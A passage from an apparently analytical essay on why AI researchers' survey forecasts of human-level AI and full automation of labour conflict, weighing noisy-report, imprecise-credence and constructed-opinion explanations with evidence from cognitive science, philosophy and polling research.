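Nobody has memories of HLMI to count. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, offer a model that suits unprecedented events better. People imagine a few ways that things might go, count how many include the event, and then move the result towards the middle because they know the sample is small. If *S* of *N* imagined futures include HLMI, the estimate is

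(*S* + β) / (*N* + 2β),

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose β is 1 and a researcher imagines five futures. If HLMI arrives in three of them, the estimate is 4/7, or 57%, instead of 60%. If it arrives in none, the estimate is 1/7, or 14%, instead of 0%.

The average of such estimates follows the same formula as before, with *d* equal to β/(*N* + 2β), but Zhu and colleagues interpret it differently. They see the pull towards the middle as a sensible hedge by someone working from a few examples, one that makes the estimates more accurate but somewhat less coherent. This interpretation does not change the arithmetic for the survey, so the averages for HLMI and FAOL remain in the wrong order.

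The Bayesian Sampler might explain why researchers have had trouble finding a link between coherence and accuracy, for example among the economists who estimated the risks of prostate cancer. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* reports a positive relationship, and shows that the model can reproduce it and account for earlier studies that found none.

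The model doesn't easily explain how often people in the survey answered zero. At least half of those asked about FAOL within ten years gave it a 0% chance. With β at 1, a respondent who rounds to the nearest whole percent would have to imagine about 200 futures, all without FAOL, before answering zero. Zhu and colleagues also estimated β from how often English speakers use phrases like "doubtful" and "likely", and got 0.27. That reduces the number to just over fifty, which is still a lot for a survey question. Some respondents probably rounded more coarsely, and others may have ruled FAOL out without imagining any futures.

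A later version better explains the gap between HLMI and FAOL. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that people imagine each case independently. In its model, each imagined case tends to resemble the last, so the estimate depends on where the person starts. This would explain why people give a higher probability to "baby bottles and other bottles made of glass" than to "bottles made of glass", although the two descriptions cover the same bottles. A typical example starts people among many more glass bottles, which raises their estimate, while an unusual one, such as a shampoo bottle, lowers it.

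The occupation questions before FAOL could have worked the same way. If respondents began by imagining futures in which machines struggle with surgery, they could have given very low answers even though their underlying credence in FAOL was at least as high as their credence in HLMI. This seems to me the best case for treating the FAOL answers as distorted reports of a coherent belief.

According to Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, the influence of the starting point disappears only after a person has drawn many samples. This explanation therefore also predicts that respondents who think for an hour will give closer answers for HLMI and FAOL than respondents who think for a minute. If the gap stayed the same, that would be evidence against the explanation.

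Even if the prediction came true, it would be debatable whether the respondents had definite credences when they took the survey. In this model, a person's "underlying" credence is the one they would approach by imagining more and more futures. A researcher who has never done this may have what they need to form a credence in FAOL without yet having a settled level of confidence that guides their plans.

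### Random and systematic error

The different kinds of error are easier to keep apart if we add a term to the model:

answer = credence + *b* + *e*.

Here *b* is an error shared by everyone who gets the same question, and *e* is an error that varies between people and occasions. Averaging over many respondents removes most of *e*, apart from the pull towards the middle, but doesn't reduce *b*. If a thousand people weigh themselves on a scale that reads two kilos too high, the average reading will be two kilos too high.

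*e* certainly exists. Sanborn and colleagues review experiments in which people judged the probability of the same event differently on different occasions, even though they had learned nothing in between. The variation was largest for probabilities near 50%. In other tasks, such as tapping a key every three seconds, one error tended to carry over into the next. If judgements about AI work the same way, a respondent's three answers about HLMI probably share some error, and averaging them would remove less of it than averaging the answers of three different people.

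But the conflicts in the survey are mostly between group averages and medians, so they must come largely from *b*. They also recurred in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, reported by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which used a somewhat different definition of human-level AI. The fixed-probabilities wording again produced shorter timelines, this time by 57%.

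Someone who thinks the answers report definite credences must therefore say that at least one wording is biased, and ought to be able to say which. The noise models don't show which wording is biased. When a group's credence is 50%, random misreading has no effect on the average, since (1 − 2*d*) × 0.5 + *d* is 0.5 whatever *d* is. Yet the wordings disagree most plainly at 50%, which the median respondent reaches for HLMI after 20 years under the fixed-probabilities wording and 40 under the fixed-years wording. At lower probabilities, noise would raise the fixed-years answers and make HLMI look closer, so correcting for it would move the fixed-years dates even later, further from the fixed-probabilities dates.

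Research on confidence intervals gives some reason to prefer the fixed-years wording. Zhu and colleagues report that when people have to produce a range, such as one they are 60% sure contains the number of dots in a cloud they glimpsed, they make it much too narrow. People who are given a range and judge the probability that it contains the answer do fairly well. Their explanation is that the few values people imagine rarely include the extremes, so a range based on them is too narrow, but the share of those values that falls inside a given range is right on average. Naming the years for a 10% and a 90% chance of HLMI is rather like producing a range, and judging the chance of HLMI by a given year is like evaluating one.

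The comparison doesn't explain the survey's results. If the fixed-probabilities respondents had given ranges that were too narrow, their 10% date would be too late, their 90% date too early, and their 50% date about right. But their 10% date is earlier than in the fixed-years answers, at 5 years instead of 10, and their 50% date is earlier too. Something besides narrow ranges must be making their dates earlier.

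Scoring old forecasts can show which wording produced more accurate answers, but not which produced answers closer to the respondents' beliefs. The 2016 respondents gave probabilities for various AI milestones within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, so anyone with the data can now score the two wordings against what happened. But if AI researchers were too sceptical in 2016, the wording that captured their scepticism more faithfully would get the worse score.

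AI Impacts combines the answers to the two wordings with equal weight. This gives an unbiased estimate of the respondents' credences only if the two errors are equal and opposite, and no evidence suggests that they are. The same problem affects the noisy-report reading as a whole. The survey asked about HLMI and FAOL in two wordings each, producing four typical answers. If each question can have its own error, any four answers are compatible with a single underlying credence. The reading is therefore informative only with independent evidence about the size of at least one of those errors.

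### Asking the same people again

Another way to look for definite credences is to ask people the same question twice. If a belief persists, a person's answers should stay near the same value, unless the person learns something new. Lindley and colleagues were pessimistic about such tests, because people remember their first answer and repeat it.

A gap of three years largely avoids that problem. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had responded to the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. These people answered the HLMI question again in its original wording. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, a difference that was not statistically significant.

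For the 27 panel members who had the fixed-probabilities wording, Zhang and colleagues also give the median answers, in years from the date of each survey:

| Probability of HLMI | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 47 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 97 years | 100 years |

The 50% date moved earlier, from 2063 to 2059, while the 10% and 90% dates each moved six years later. So the panel's combined forecast became later even though more than half of its members gave a slightly earlier middle date. With so few people, both changes could easily be due to chance. A sample of 27 can only place the median between about the eighth and the twentieth answer, a range that covers nearly half of the group.

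The medians are compatible with both stable and unstable individual beliefs. If one researcher's answer went from 20 years to 80 and another's went from 80 to 20, the group's median wouldn't move. To find out whether individuals are consistent, we would need to compare each person's two answers. Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because everyone got the same wording twice, and any error caused by the wording would have appeared both times and looked like stability. A poor match would be ambiguous too, since real news about AI between 2016 and 2019 might have changed a sensible person's credence.

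The panel may also be unrepresentative. Only 14% of respondents took their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of non-respondents, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner.

A better test would question the same people twice, a few weeks apart, and switch the wording for half of them the second time. If people have definite credences and report them with ordinary random error, those who keep the same wording should give scattered but similar answers, and those who switch should shift by a similar amount. If people's answers under one wording barely predicted their answers under the other, it would be hard to argue that both reported the same belief.

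### One curve from both questions

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and combines them into a single forecast. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a curve to each respondent's three answers, so that it passes exactly through all of them.
2. Put the HLMI and FAOL curves together, in both wordings, and resample the FAOL answers so that the two milestones count equally even though fewer people answered about FAOL.
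3. Take the median probability for each year.

The result is a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The case for pooling is partly practical. People tend to repeat one headline figure, and if the organisers publish two, readers will choose between them. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven reported at least one of the forecasts. Six of these gave only the HLMI forecast, and one gave both. A pooled forecast would at least include the FAOL answers.

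However, the pooled curve can be somebody's credence only if respondents thought of HLMI and FAOL as the same event, so that each person had one credence to report. The task question would also have to make answers too early by about as much as the occupation question made them too late, and the errors from the two wordings would have to balance in the same way. Equal weighting relies on the assumption that these errors balance, but nothing in the data supports it. If only one of the two questions distorted people's answers, the other should get all the weight.

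If HLMI and FAOL are different events, the pooled curve doesn't give the probability of either, because it combines some people's curves for HLMI with other people's curves for FAOL. A coherent person would have a separate curve for each event.

The description that Adamczewski suggests, "the median expert thinks this is 20% likely by 2048", has further problems. As Adamczewski notes, no expert directly answered a question about 2048. The median expert may also be a different person for different years, since someone in the middle of the group for 2048 may be near the top or bottom for 2103. There may also be very few experts near the median. In the fitted curves for FAOL alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0 and the other near 1, so an average or median between them describes a view that few respondents hold.

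Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" because it depends so much on the framing, but argues that useful results require some aggregation. That is a fair defence of using the pooled curve to summarise the answers. But reading "50% by 2073" as a measurement of what AI researchers believe requires an assumption about errors that this argument doesn't supply.

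## Answers as points from a range of credences

The noisy-report reading requires large errors because it assigns each researcher a single credence in each milestone. If a researcher's belief instead covers a range of probabilities, two conflicting answers could both fall within that range, and neither would have to be a mistake.

### Many probabilities for one person

A researcher who is rather doubtful about HLMI within forty years may be unable to choose between a credence of 0.30 and one of 0.31, however long they think about it. Philosophers and statisticians call this state an imprecise credence and represent it with a set of probability functions. Each function gives every claim a single probability and obeys the laws of probability. The lowest probability these functions give a claim is its *lower probability*, and the highest is its *upper probability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia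 of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions and together represent one person's beliefs.

Imagine a researcher whose committee includes these three members:

| Member | HLMI within 40 years | FAOL within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Most sceptical | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| In between | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Most optimistic | 0.50 | 0.60 |

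If no other member falls outside these limits, the researcher's credence ranges from 0.05 to 0.50 for HLMI and from 0.10 to 0.60 for FAOL. Suppose also that every member assigns FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI, so that the researcher's beliefs respect the entailment.

The survey accepts only one number per question. If the researcher gives the optimist's number for HLMI and the sceptic's number for FAOL, the answers are 0.50 and 0.10, the same as the longest-range medians in 2023. No member of the committee would give both answers, although each answer matches some member's.

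### How a range differs from other kinds of doubt

A person can be unsure whether something will happen and still have a precise credence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads. Similarly, a respondent who gives 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI is very unsure when it will arrive, but all three answers could come from one curve. A researcher with imprecise credences has a band of curves. The brackets in AI Impacts' results differ from both uncertainty and imprecision, since they reflect disagreement between researchers.

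It is harder to tell an imprecise credence from a precise one that the person can't identify. The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on this distinction. Someone might have a credence of 0.27 but know only that it is between 0.2 and 0.4, just as people without a scale still have a definite weight. Someone with an imprecise credence covering that range would also report "20 to 40%", but the two people might make different choices.

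The economist Daniel Ellsberg described such choices in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than blue, and the second suggests the opposite. No single credence explains both preferences, even one the person can't identify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie Steele concludes that a range can justify these choices only if the belief itself is imprecise.

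One could offer AI researchers a similar choice between $100 if a fair coin lands heads and $100 if HLMI arrives within forty years, and then between the same coin and $100 if HLMI doesn't arrive by then. A researcher who strictly preferred the coin both times couldn't be acting on a definite credence, because the chances of HLMI and of no HLMI can't both be below one half. However, Al-Najjar and Weinstein have suggested that people avoid Ellsberg's unknown odds because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage, and researchers might distrust a bet on HLMI for the same reason.

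### Separate prices for buying and selling

In the simplest betting account, a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true has one fair price. Peter Walley, in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), used two prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay to buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the least they would accept to sell it. They needn't trade at prices in between.

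Our researcher would buy an HLMI ticket for up to $0.05 and sell one for $0.50 or more. For a FAOL ticket, the prices are $0.10 and $0.60. In the Dutch book against the forecaster with precise credences of 0.5 and 0.1, the bookmaker sold the forecaster an HLMI ticket for $0.50 and bought a FAOL ticket from them for $0.10. The researcher with imprecise credences would refuse both trades, because they would pay at most $0.05 for an HLMI ticket and accept no less than $0.60 for a FAOL ticket. If a bookmaker offered the reverse trades, the researcher would sell an HLMI ticket for $0.50 and buy a FAOL ticket for $0.10, gaining at least $0.40 whatever happened.

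No other combination of such bets would guarantee them a loss either. Every committee member gives a claim at least its lower probability, so every member expects a ticket bought at that price to break even or better on average. The same is true of tickets sold at the upper probability. Every member therefore expects any package of these trades to break even or better, which would be impossible if the package lost money in every outcome.

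Walley called this *avoiding sure loss*. It is a weak requirement, because a person's prices meet it if at least one probability function fits between them. But imprecise beliefs can still fail it and so be incoherent. Ranges of 0.40 to 0.50 for HLMI and 0.05 to 0.10 for FAOL would fail, since someone who bought an HLMI ticket for $0.40 and sold a FAOL ticket for $0.10 would lose at least $0.30.

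### How wide the ranges must be

Only wide ranges can contain both 2023 answers. If the committee includes a member who gives HLMI 0.50, that member must give FAOL at least 0.50. If it also includes one who gives FAOL 0.10, that member can give HLMI at most 0.10. The range for each milestone must therefore stretch from 0.10 or lower to 0.50 or higher, which makes both at least 40 points wide. In general, if someone's answers are *h* for HLMI and *f* for FAOL, then

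width of each range ≥ *h* − *f*.

The twenty-year medians of 30% and 2% require ranges at least 28 points wide. The two wordings of the HLMI question produced median answers of 30% and 50% for HLMI within twenty years, which fit in a narrower range of 20 points.

Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the same inequality gives a minimum average width for the whole group's ranges, even though nobody answered both questions. In Adamczewski's figures for the fixed-years wording, the average answers were 54.6% for HLMI within 40 years and 24.7% for FAOL within 50. If everyone's answers fell inside their own ranges, the ranges for each milestone must have been at least about 30 points wide on average, counting a precise credence as a range of zero width.

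### What would select one end of the range

Wide ranges alone don't explain the conflict. If our researcher always answered with the midpoint, the answers would be 0.275 for HLMI and 0.35 for FAOL, which are in the right order. Any other fixed position would also give coherent answers. Let *k* be the position in the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, so that

answer = lower probability + *k* × (upper probability − lower probability).

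Both ends of the FAOL range are at least as high as those of the HLMI range, so using the same *k* for both questions never puts FAOL below HLMI. Choosing positions at random wouldn't explain the survey either, because the FAOL answers would still be at least as high as the HLMI answers on average. Many researchers must have answered from near the top of their HLMI range and near the bottom of their FAOL range.

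Perhaps the HLMI question made respondents think of successes and the occupation questions made them think of obstacles. But then those associations provide most of the explanation, and the range only limits how far the answers could move.

The range reading better explains the answers to the two wordings of the HLMI question. Suppose people start from zero and stop at the first answer that doesn't seem clearly wrong. When asked for the probability of HLMI within twenty years, they start at 0% and stop at the bottom of their range. When asked for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance, they start from today and stop when their most optimistic curve reaches 50%. The second, fixed-probabilities wording would then give earlier dates, as it has in every published edition of the survey. A researcher whose range for HLMI within twenty years was 30% to 50% would answer 30% to the first wording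 and twenty years to the second, which are exactly the median answers.

This is only a conjecture, but a survey could test it by also asking for the chance that HLMI *won't* arrive within twenty years. For the same researcher, that chance ranges from 50% to 70%, so they should stop at 50%. Added to their 30% for HLMI arriving, this makes 80%. The missing 20 points are the width of the range, which the philosopher Franz Huber interprets as the degree to which the evidence supports neither outcome. If people instead had definite credences and misread their memories at random, the two answers would add up to 100% on average.

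However, the conjecture doesn't help explain the answers about HLMI and FAOL. Within each wording, the rule selects the same end of both ranges, which would leave the milestones in the right order.

### Surveys that ask for ranges

No survey of AI researchers seems to ask for a range of probabilities. The best evidence that people have such ranges comes from a question about health. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, reported on questions they added to the 2016 Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans aged 50 and over. They asked people without dementia how likely they were to develop it, as a percentage. Those who gave a number then said whether it was exact or rounded, and those who had rounded could replace it with a more exact number or a range.

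Of the 1,255 people with usable answers, 35% said their number was exact and 14% replaced a rounded number with a more exact one. The researchers classed another 46% as having imprecise probabilities, and most of them gave a range. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and the middle 80% of ranges were between 10 and 80 points wide. Imprecision wasn't significantly related to measured cognitive ability, so it doesn't seem to come from being bad with numbers.

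These ranges could easily explain the 20-point difference between the two HLMI wordings, but the conflict between HLMI and FAOL is harder to explain this way. Among people who gave ranges, the lower ends averaged 15.6% and the upper ends 45.8%, a difference of about 30 points. If everyone else's range is counted as having zero width, the average for the whole sample falls to about 14 points. AI researchers' ranges would need to be about twice as wide on average to fit the survey answers on HLMI and FAOL.

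Respondents might well have ranges of credences about AI timelines. When Giustinelli and colleagues told respondents to imagine knowing whether they would develop dementia, the share with imprecise probabilities of needing long-term care, or of insuring against it, fell from nearly half to between 17% and 27%. This suggests that people are imprecise partly because they lack information. People have even less information about when HLMI will be built, because medical researchers have estimated the lifetime risk of dementia but there is no record of how long other civilisations took to build HLMI.

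Of the 442 people in the same survey who gave a forced answer and then a range, 31% gave a range that didn't contain their answer, and about half of those missed by more than 10 points. Only 11% had started with the midpoint of their range. Perhaps the first answer was careless, or perhaps the follow-up questions made people think again. Either way, the range reading would have to allow for error as well.

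Answers of zero are also hard to explain with ranges. At least half of the people AI Impacts asked about FAOL within ten years gave it a 0% chance. In the dementia survey, 73% of those who answered zero said they meant exactly that, and only 16% had imprecise probabilities. If most AI researchers who answered zero for FAOL also meant exactly zero, they had no range for FAOL, and they would have had to answer zero for HLMI too to be coherent. The median answer for HLMI within ten years was 10%.

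Some answers stand for a range only because people round them. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of rounding in an earlier edition of the health survey. They proposed using each person's pattern of answers to infer how coarsely that person rounds. For instance, if someone always answers in multiples of ten, we might read their 30% as anything from 25% to 35%. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that about half of respondents give finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale.

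Rounding to the nearest ten would move each answer by at most 5 points, so it could explain at most 10 points of the 40-point gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers. Even if "50%" for HLMI meant anything from 25% to 75%, and "10%" for FAOL meant anything from 5% to 15%, the two ranges wouldn't overlap.

Rounding can explain many smaller differences. de Bresser (2016) compared the estimates that the same Dutch people gave of their own chances of survival in two surveys in the same month. One survey accepted any whole percentage and the other used an 11-point scale. Only 20% of the answers were consistent at face value, but allowing for rounding raised this to up to 70%. Rounding therefore left at least 30% unexplained, even though most people have thought more about their own survival than about HLMI.

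AI Impacts could test the range reading by letting respondents add a range to each answer. If the reading is right, the two wordings should produce different numbers but similar ranges, and the wording should affect people with narrow ranges least. If the ranges moved with the numbers, it would be hard to argue that respondents already had a settled range. Without measured ranges, the reading makes few predictions, because a range from 0 to 1 is compatible with any answer.

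Asking for ranges wouldn't settle Levi's question about whether a person has a precise credence they can't identify. *Capturing richer information* reports that people mark wider ranges when they are less certain, including when a question's wording causes the uncertainty. But its answer format isn't designed to distinguish a range that contains one true value from a range that is itself the answer.

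### Whether imprecise credences are rational

Philosophers disagree about whether researchers should have imprecise credences, even if they do have them. Joyce's case for imprecise credences begins by comparing a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with one that nobody has tossed or knows to be fair or biased. A person with precise credences might give both a 0.5 chance of heads, although the evidence for each is very different. A person with imprecise credences can show this difference by giving the tested coin exactly 0.5 and the untested one a wide range. A 50% chance of HLMI within forty years seems more like the 50% for the untested coin.

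Defenders of precise credences reply that beliefs about a tested coin and an untested one would respond differently to new evidence, because one more head changes a credence much less after a hundred tosses than before any. A researcher could likewise have a precise credence in HLMI that one impressive new system would change considerably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin, since someone with a credence of 0.5 in heads for each coin would consider both bets equally likely to win.

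Adam Elga argued against imprecise credences in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), using two bets offered one after the other. Here is a version with our researcher's range for HLMI within forty years:

| Bet | If HLMI arrives | If it doesn't | Expected value across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$20 | +$10 | −$5.00 to +$8.50 |
| B | +$25 | −$5 | −$3.50 to +$10.00 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5.00 |

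The committee disagrees about whether each bet is worth taking, which seems to allow the researcher to refuse A and then B, even though refusing both gives up a certain $5. Anyone with a precise credence who maximised expected value would accept at least one of the bets, because A is favourable at any credence below 1/3 and B at any credence above 1/6. So although separate buying and selling prices protect people from a sure loss, people who use them can still turn down a sure gain.

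Elga originally claimed that no decision rule for imprecise credences could forbid refusing both bets. Jake Chandler, as well as Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that one kind of rule does, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that this kind of rule gives odd advice in other cases, and that it may be acceptable to let a person refuse both. The encyclopedia adds that a problem with making decisions needn't be a fault in the beliefs behind them.

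Another objection is that evidence can't narrow a range for HLMI that runs from 0 to 1, because a committee member who is certain either way will stay certain. Our researcher's narrower range can change. Evidence that is three times as likely if HLMI is coming as it is otherwise would raise both ends of the range, from 0.05–0.50 to about 0.14–0.75, but would also widen it. Evidence that is a hundred times as likely would narrow the original range to about 0.84–0.99.

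Roger White found a stranger case, in which evidence makes a precise credence imprecise. Suppose our researcher has a range of 0.05 to 0.50 for some claim X. A friend who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin, writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and writes the other on the tails side. The friend covers up the coin's markings and tosses it, and it lands with "X" showing. The coin has landed heads if and only if X is true, so the researcher's credence in heads changes from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.05 to 0.50. Each committee member is responding sensibly, even though it seems odd that an apparently uninformative label could have this effect. Anyone who doubts X should suspect that "X" is on the tails side.

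If Elga is right, researchers ought to have a single number to give when a survey requires one, and those with a range should settle on one coherent set of credences before they answer. On Joyce's view, requiring one number loses information, and anyone who acts on the answer is relying on more precision than the evidence supports.

A city might ask our researcher whether to build a retraining centre. The centre would bring a net gain of $7 million if HLMI arrives within forty years and waste $3 million if it doesn't, so it is worth building if the chance of HLMI is at least 30%. The city would build it if it took the researcher's answer of 50% for HLMI at face value, but not if it heard only the 10% for FAOL, because it would then infer that HLMI is at most 10% likely.

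Giustinelli and colleagues describe two rules that the city could use if it knew the whole range. Under *maximin*, the city picks the option with the least bad worst case. If HLMI would leave the city worse off even with the centre, the worst case is a 50% chance of HLMI, the top of the range, so the city would build. Under *minimax regret*, the city picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best option. Building could be up to $2.5 million worse on average than not building, and not building up to $2 million worse than building, so the city would not build. Even if it knew the range, the city would therefore still have to choose between the rules.

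## Answers constructed by the question

The noisy-report and range readings both assume that respondents had a view about HLMI or FAOL before they took the survey. Perhaps many of them didn't. A researcher who has never wondered when machines will do every human job can still form an opinion within a minute by thinking of a few things that seem relevant. That opinion may be sincere, but a different question would have brought other things to mind and led to a different opinion. Neither answer would report a credence the researcher held before the survey.

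Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), explains the gap between HLMI and FAOL by comparing it to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than that of "homosexuals". Respondents presumably knew that the words mean the same thing. Alexander thinks that those with no firm opinion made one up on the spot, and that the friendlier-sounding word led some of them to express support. He expects AI timelines to leave even more room for this, because many of the experts had worked in areas such as computer vision or robot arms and might never have thought about human-level AI in the survey's terms.

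### People with no opinion to report

Political scientists have argued about made-up opinions since Philip Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* in 1964. Converse had data on Americans who answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing coins. Suppose a share *s* of people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. Then

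*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 13/20,

which makes *s* equal to 0.3. On that assumption, only three people in ten had an opinion.

Converse had reason to make this assumption because people's first answers predicted their third answers just as accurately as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers would be expected to predict better. Answers to the question about the role of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity almost exactly matched a mixture of people who never changed and people who answered at random. Answers to the other questions fitted this pattern less well.

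AI Impacts' respondents may have been just as willing to answer without an opinion. Grace and colleagues report that about 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it, even though they could skip all but one of the questions. The high response rate is weak evidence of this by itself, since people with opinions would answer too.

But neither random answers nor random errors can explain the survey's main contradictions. Something must also push many people's answers in the same direction.

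### Answers drawn from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer such an explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. One of their examples is a teacher who told an interviewer in May 1987 that the American government should spend more because education was in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention education. The answers weren't random, and the teacher seems to have meant both.

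Their model starts from *considerations*, which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, some of these come to mind, partly by chance, although recent thoughts are more likely to. The person then answers by averaging the ones that came to mind. Someone who rarely thinks about the issue and has to answer quickly may think of only one.

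Zaller and Feldman tested the model with a survey of people interviewed twice, a month apart. Interviewers asked half of the respondents what had gone through their minds as they answered. Among people whose remarks in both interviews all favoured one side, 87% to 96% gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue. Among those whose remarks were evenly split, 50% to 59% did, though there were only 25 such cases across three issues. Conflict within a single interview hardly predicted whether someone would change their answer. People like the teacher seem to think of one side at a time, without noticing that they also hold reasons for the other.

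The model may not fit everyone. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that some people, such as political activists, may have considerations that all support the same answer. Zaller later wrote that the fuller version of the model explains attitudes people take from political elites, but leaves out other attitudes that are less conventional and harder to shape. A researcher who has worked out their own view of AI timelines might also be hard to sway.

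### Two researchers and two questions

AI Impacts asked for probabilities, not for a choice between two sides, so the model needs a small extension. Suppose that each consideration suggests a probability, and that the answer is the average of those that come to mind:

answer = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n*.

Imagine two researchers who know the same things about AI. AI Impacts asks the first one for the chance of HLMI within twenty years. On the model, the answer might come about like this:

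1. The researcher reads "every task" and takes the question to be about how capable AI is becoming.
2. Three considerations come to mind. Chatbots that write essays suggest a chance of 50%, the recent speed of progress suggests 35%, and robots that struggle to fold laundry suggest 5%.
3. The researcher averages these and types 30%.

The second researcher reaches FAOL only after the questions about single occupations. Suppose this person chose research mathematician as a job likely to be among the last automated, and gave these chances of automation within twenty years:

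| Occupation | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Truck driver | 60% |
| Surgeon | 5% |
| Retail salesperson | 60% |
| AI researcher | 10% |
| Research mathematician | 2% |

The average is about 27%, almost the same as the first researcher's answer for HLMI. So the model produces a low answer for FAOL only if the respondent thinks about the hardest job at the expense of the easy ones, not just because they have been thinking about jobs.

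The answer about mathematicians might influence the FAOL answer because it is the most recent. It also limits the FAOL answer logically. FAOL requires the automation of every occupation, so it can't be more likely than the automation of mathematicians, and a researcher who has just typed 2% for mathematicians should type 2% or less for FAOL. That answer may be better reasoned than the 30% for HLMI. It is consistent with everything else the second researcher has written, and conflicts only with the answer they would have given about HLMI, which they weren't asked about.

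The model is less helpful in explaining the difference between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings, because everyone who answered about retail salespeople was thinking about the same job and probably had similar considerations in mind. The psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski, whose work Zaller and Feldman draw on, distinguish between forming a judgement and fitting it to the available answers. In a political survey, the second step often means choosing from a short list. AI Impacts' respondents had an empty box to fill in, and had to decide whether "quite likely, but not soon" meant 30% or 50%, or 2035 or 2050. Some of them may have already had a rough opinion and made up only the number.

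### How much respondents had thought about it

In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff contrasts the view that people already know what they value on any question a researcher might ask with the view that they have a few basic values and must work out the rest when asked. He thinks people are more likely to have a ready answer about something familiar that they have had reason to think through. Someone asked to value a cup of coffee can draw on years of buying coffee, but nobody has that kind of experience with HLMI.

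Fischhoff was writing about values, and it may be easier to accept that people invent those. Some preferences change with the method used to elicit them, and Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks of these, "in what sense do they exist?" The same question arises for credences, but evidence about AI can make one credence more reasonable than another. An opinion formed in a minute may still be a sensible response to that evidence.

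In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to when HLMI "or something similar" would be developed, and 7.6% said "a great deal". Because this figure counts only the top answer, it doesn't show that the rest had thought little about the question. On a similar question about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% said "a great deal", but 1,113 people chose either that or "a lot", compared with 621 who chose "a little" or "very little". So a good many respondents had thought about advanced AI, although a person can worry about its effects for years without putting a probability on a date.

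They also had little time to think. Grace and colleagues estimate that the median respondent took 16 minutes to complete the survey, which included an average of six or seven three-part questions about timing per person, as well as questions on other topics.

Alexander notes that the median respondent in 2022 expected that AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already beaten a former champion in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that no survey would ask about something that had already happened, but they also gave median estimates of four to ten years for five tasks that, according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT could do about three months after the survey closed. Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem. These answers suggest that respondents weren't consulting detailed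 knowledge of the field, but they don't show that respondents had no prior opinion. A vision researcher, for example, could have believed for years that poker was unsolved.

### A millionfold difference

Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect when they asked members of the public about existential risk from AI for *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Grace and colleagues report that college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart under different question formats, which is close to the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million. The estimates were far lower when the question included example odds for other unlikely events.

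These estimates are hard to interpret as noisy reports of a definite credence. The two sets differ by roughly 13 on the log-odds scale, while Lindley and colleagues' weather forecaster had a typical error of 0.5. A range of credences wide enough to contain both estimates would include almost every view from "a serious danger" to "not worth mentioning". The simplest explanation is that most of these people had no number in mind and based their answers on the numbers they saw. They may still have had a vague sense that the risk was small, which they expressed as a few percent when they saw a percentage scale and as one in millions when they saw examples of long odds.

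AI researchers' answers about HLMI vary much less. On the same scale, the medians for HLMI and FAOL within twenty years (30% and 2%) are about 3 apart, and the medians under the two HLMI wordings (30% and 50%) are less than 1 apart. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, and extinction leaves far more room for tiny probabilities. Grace and colleagues say a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but that expertise and quantitative training may protect them from shifts as large as the public's.

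### Separate credences for separate purposes

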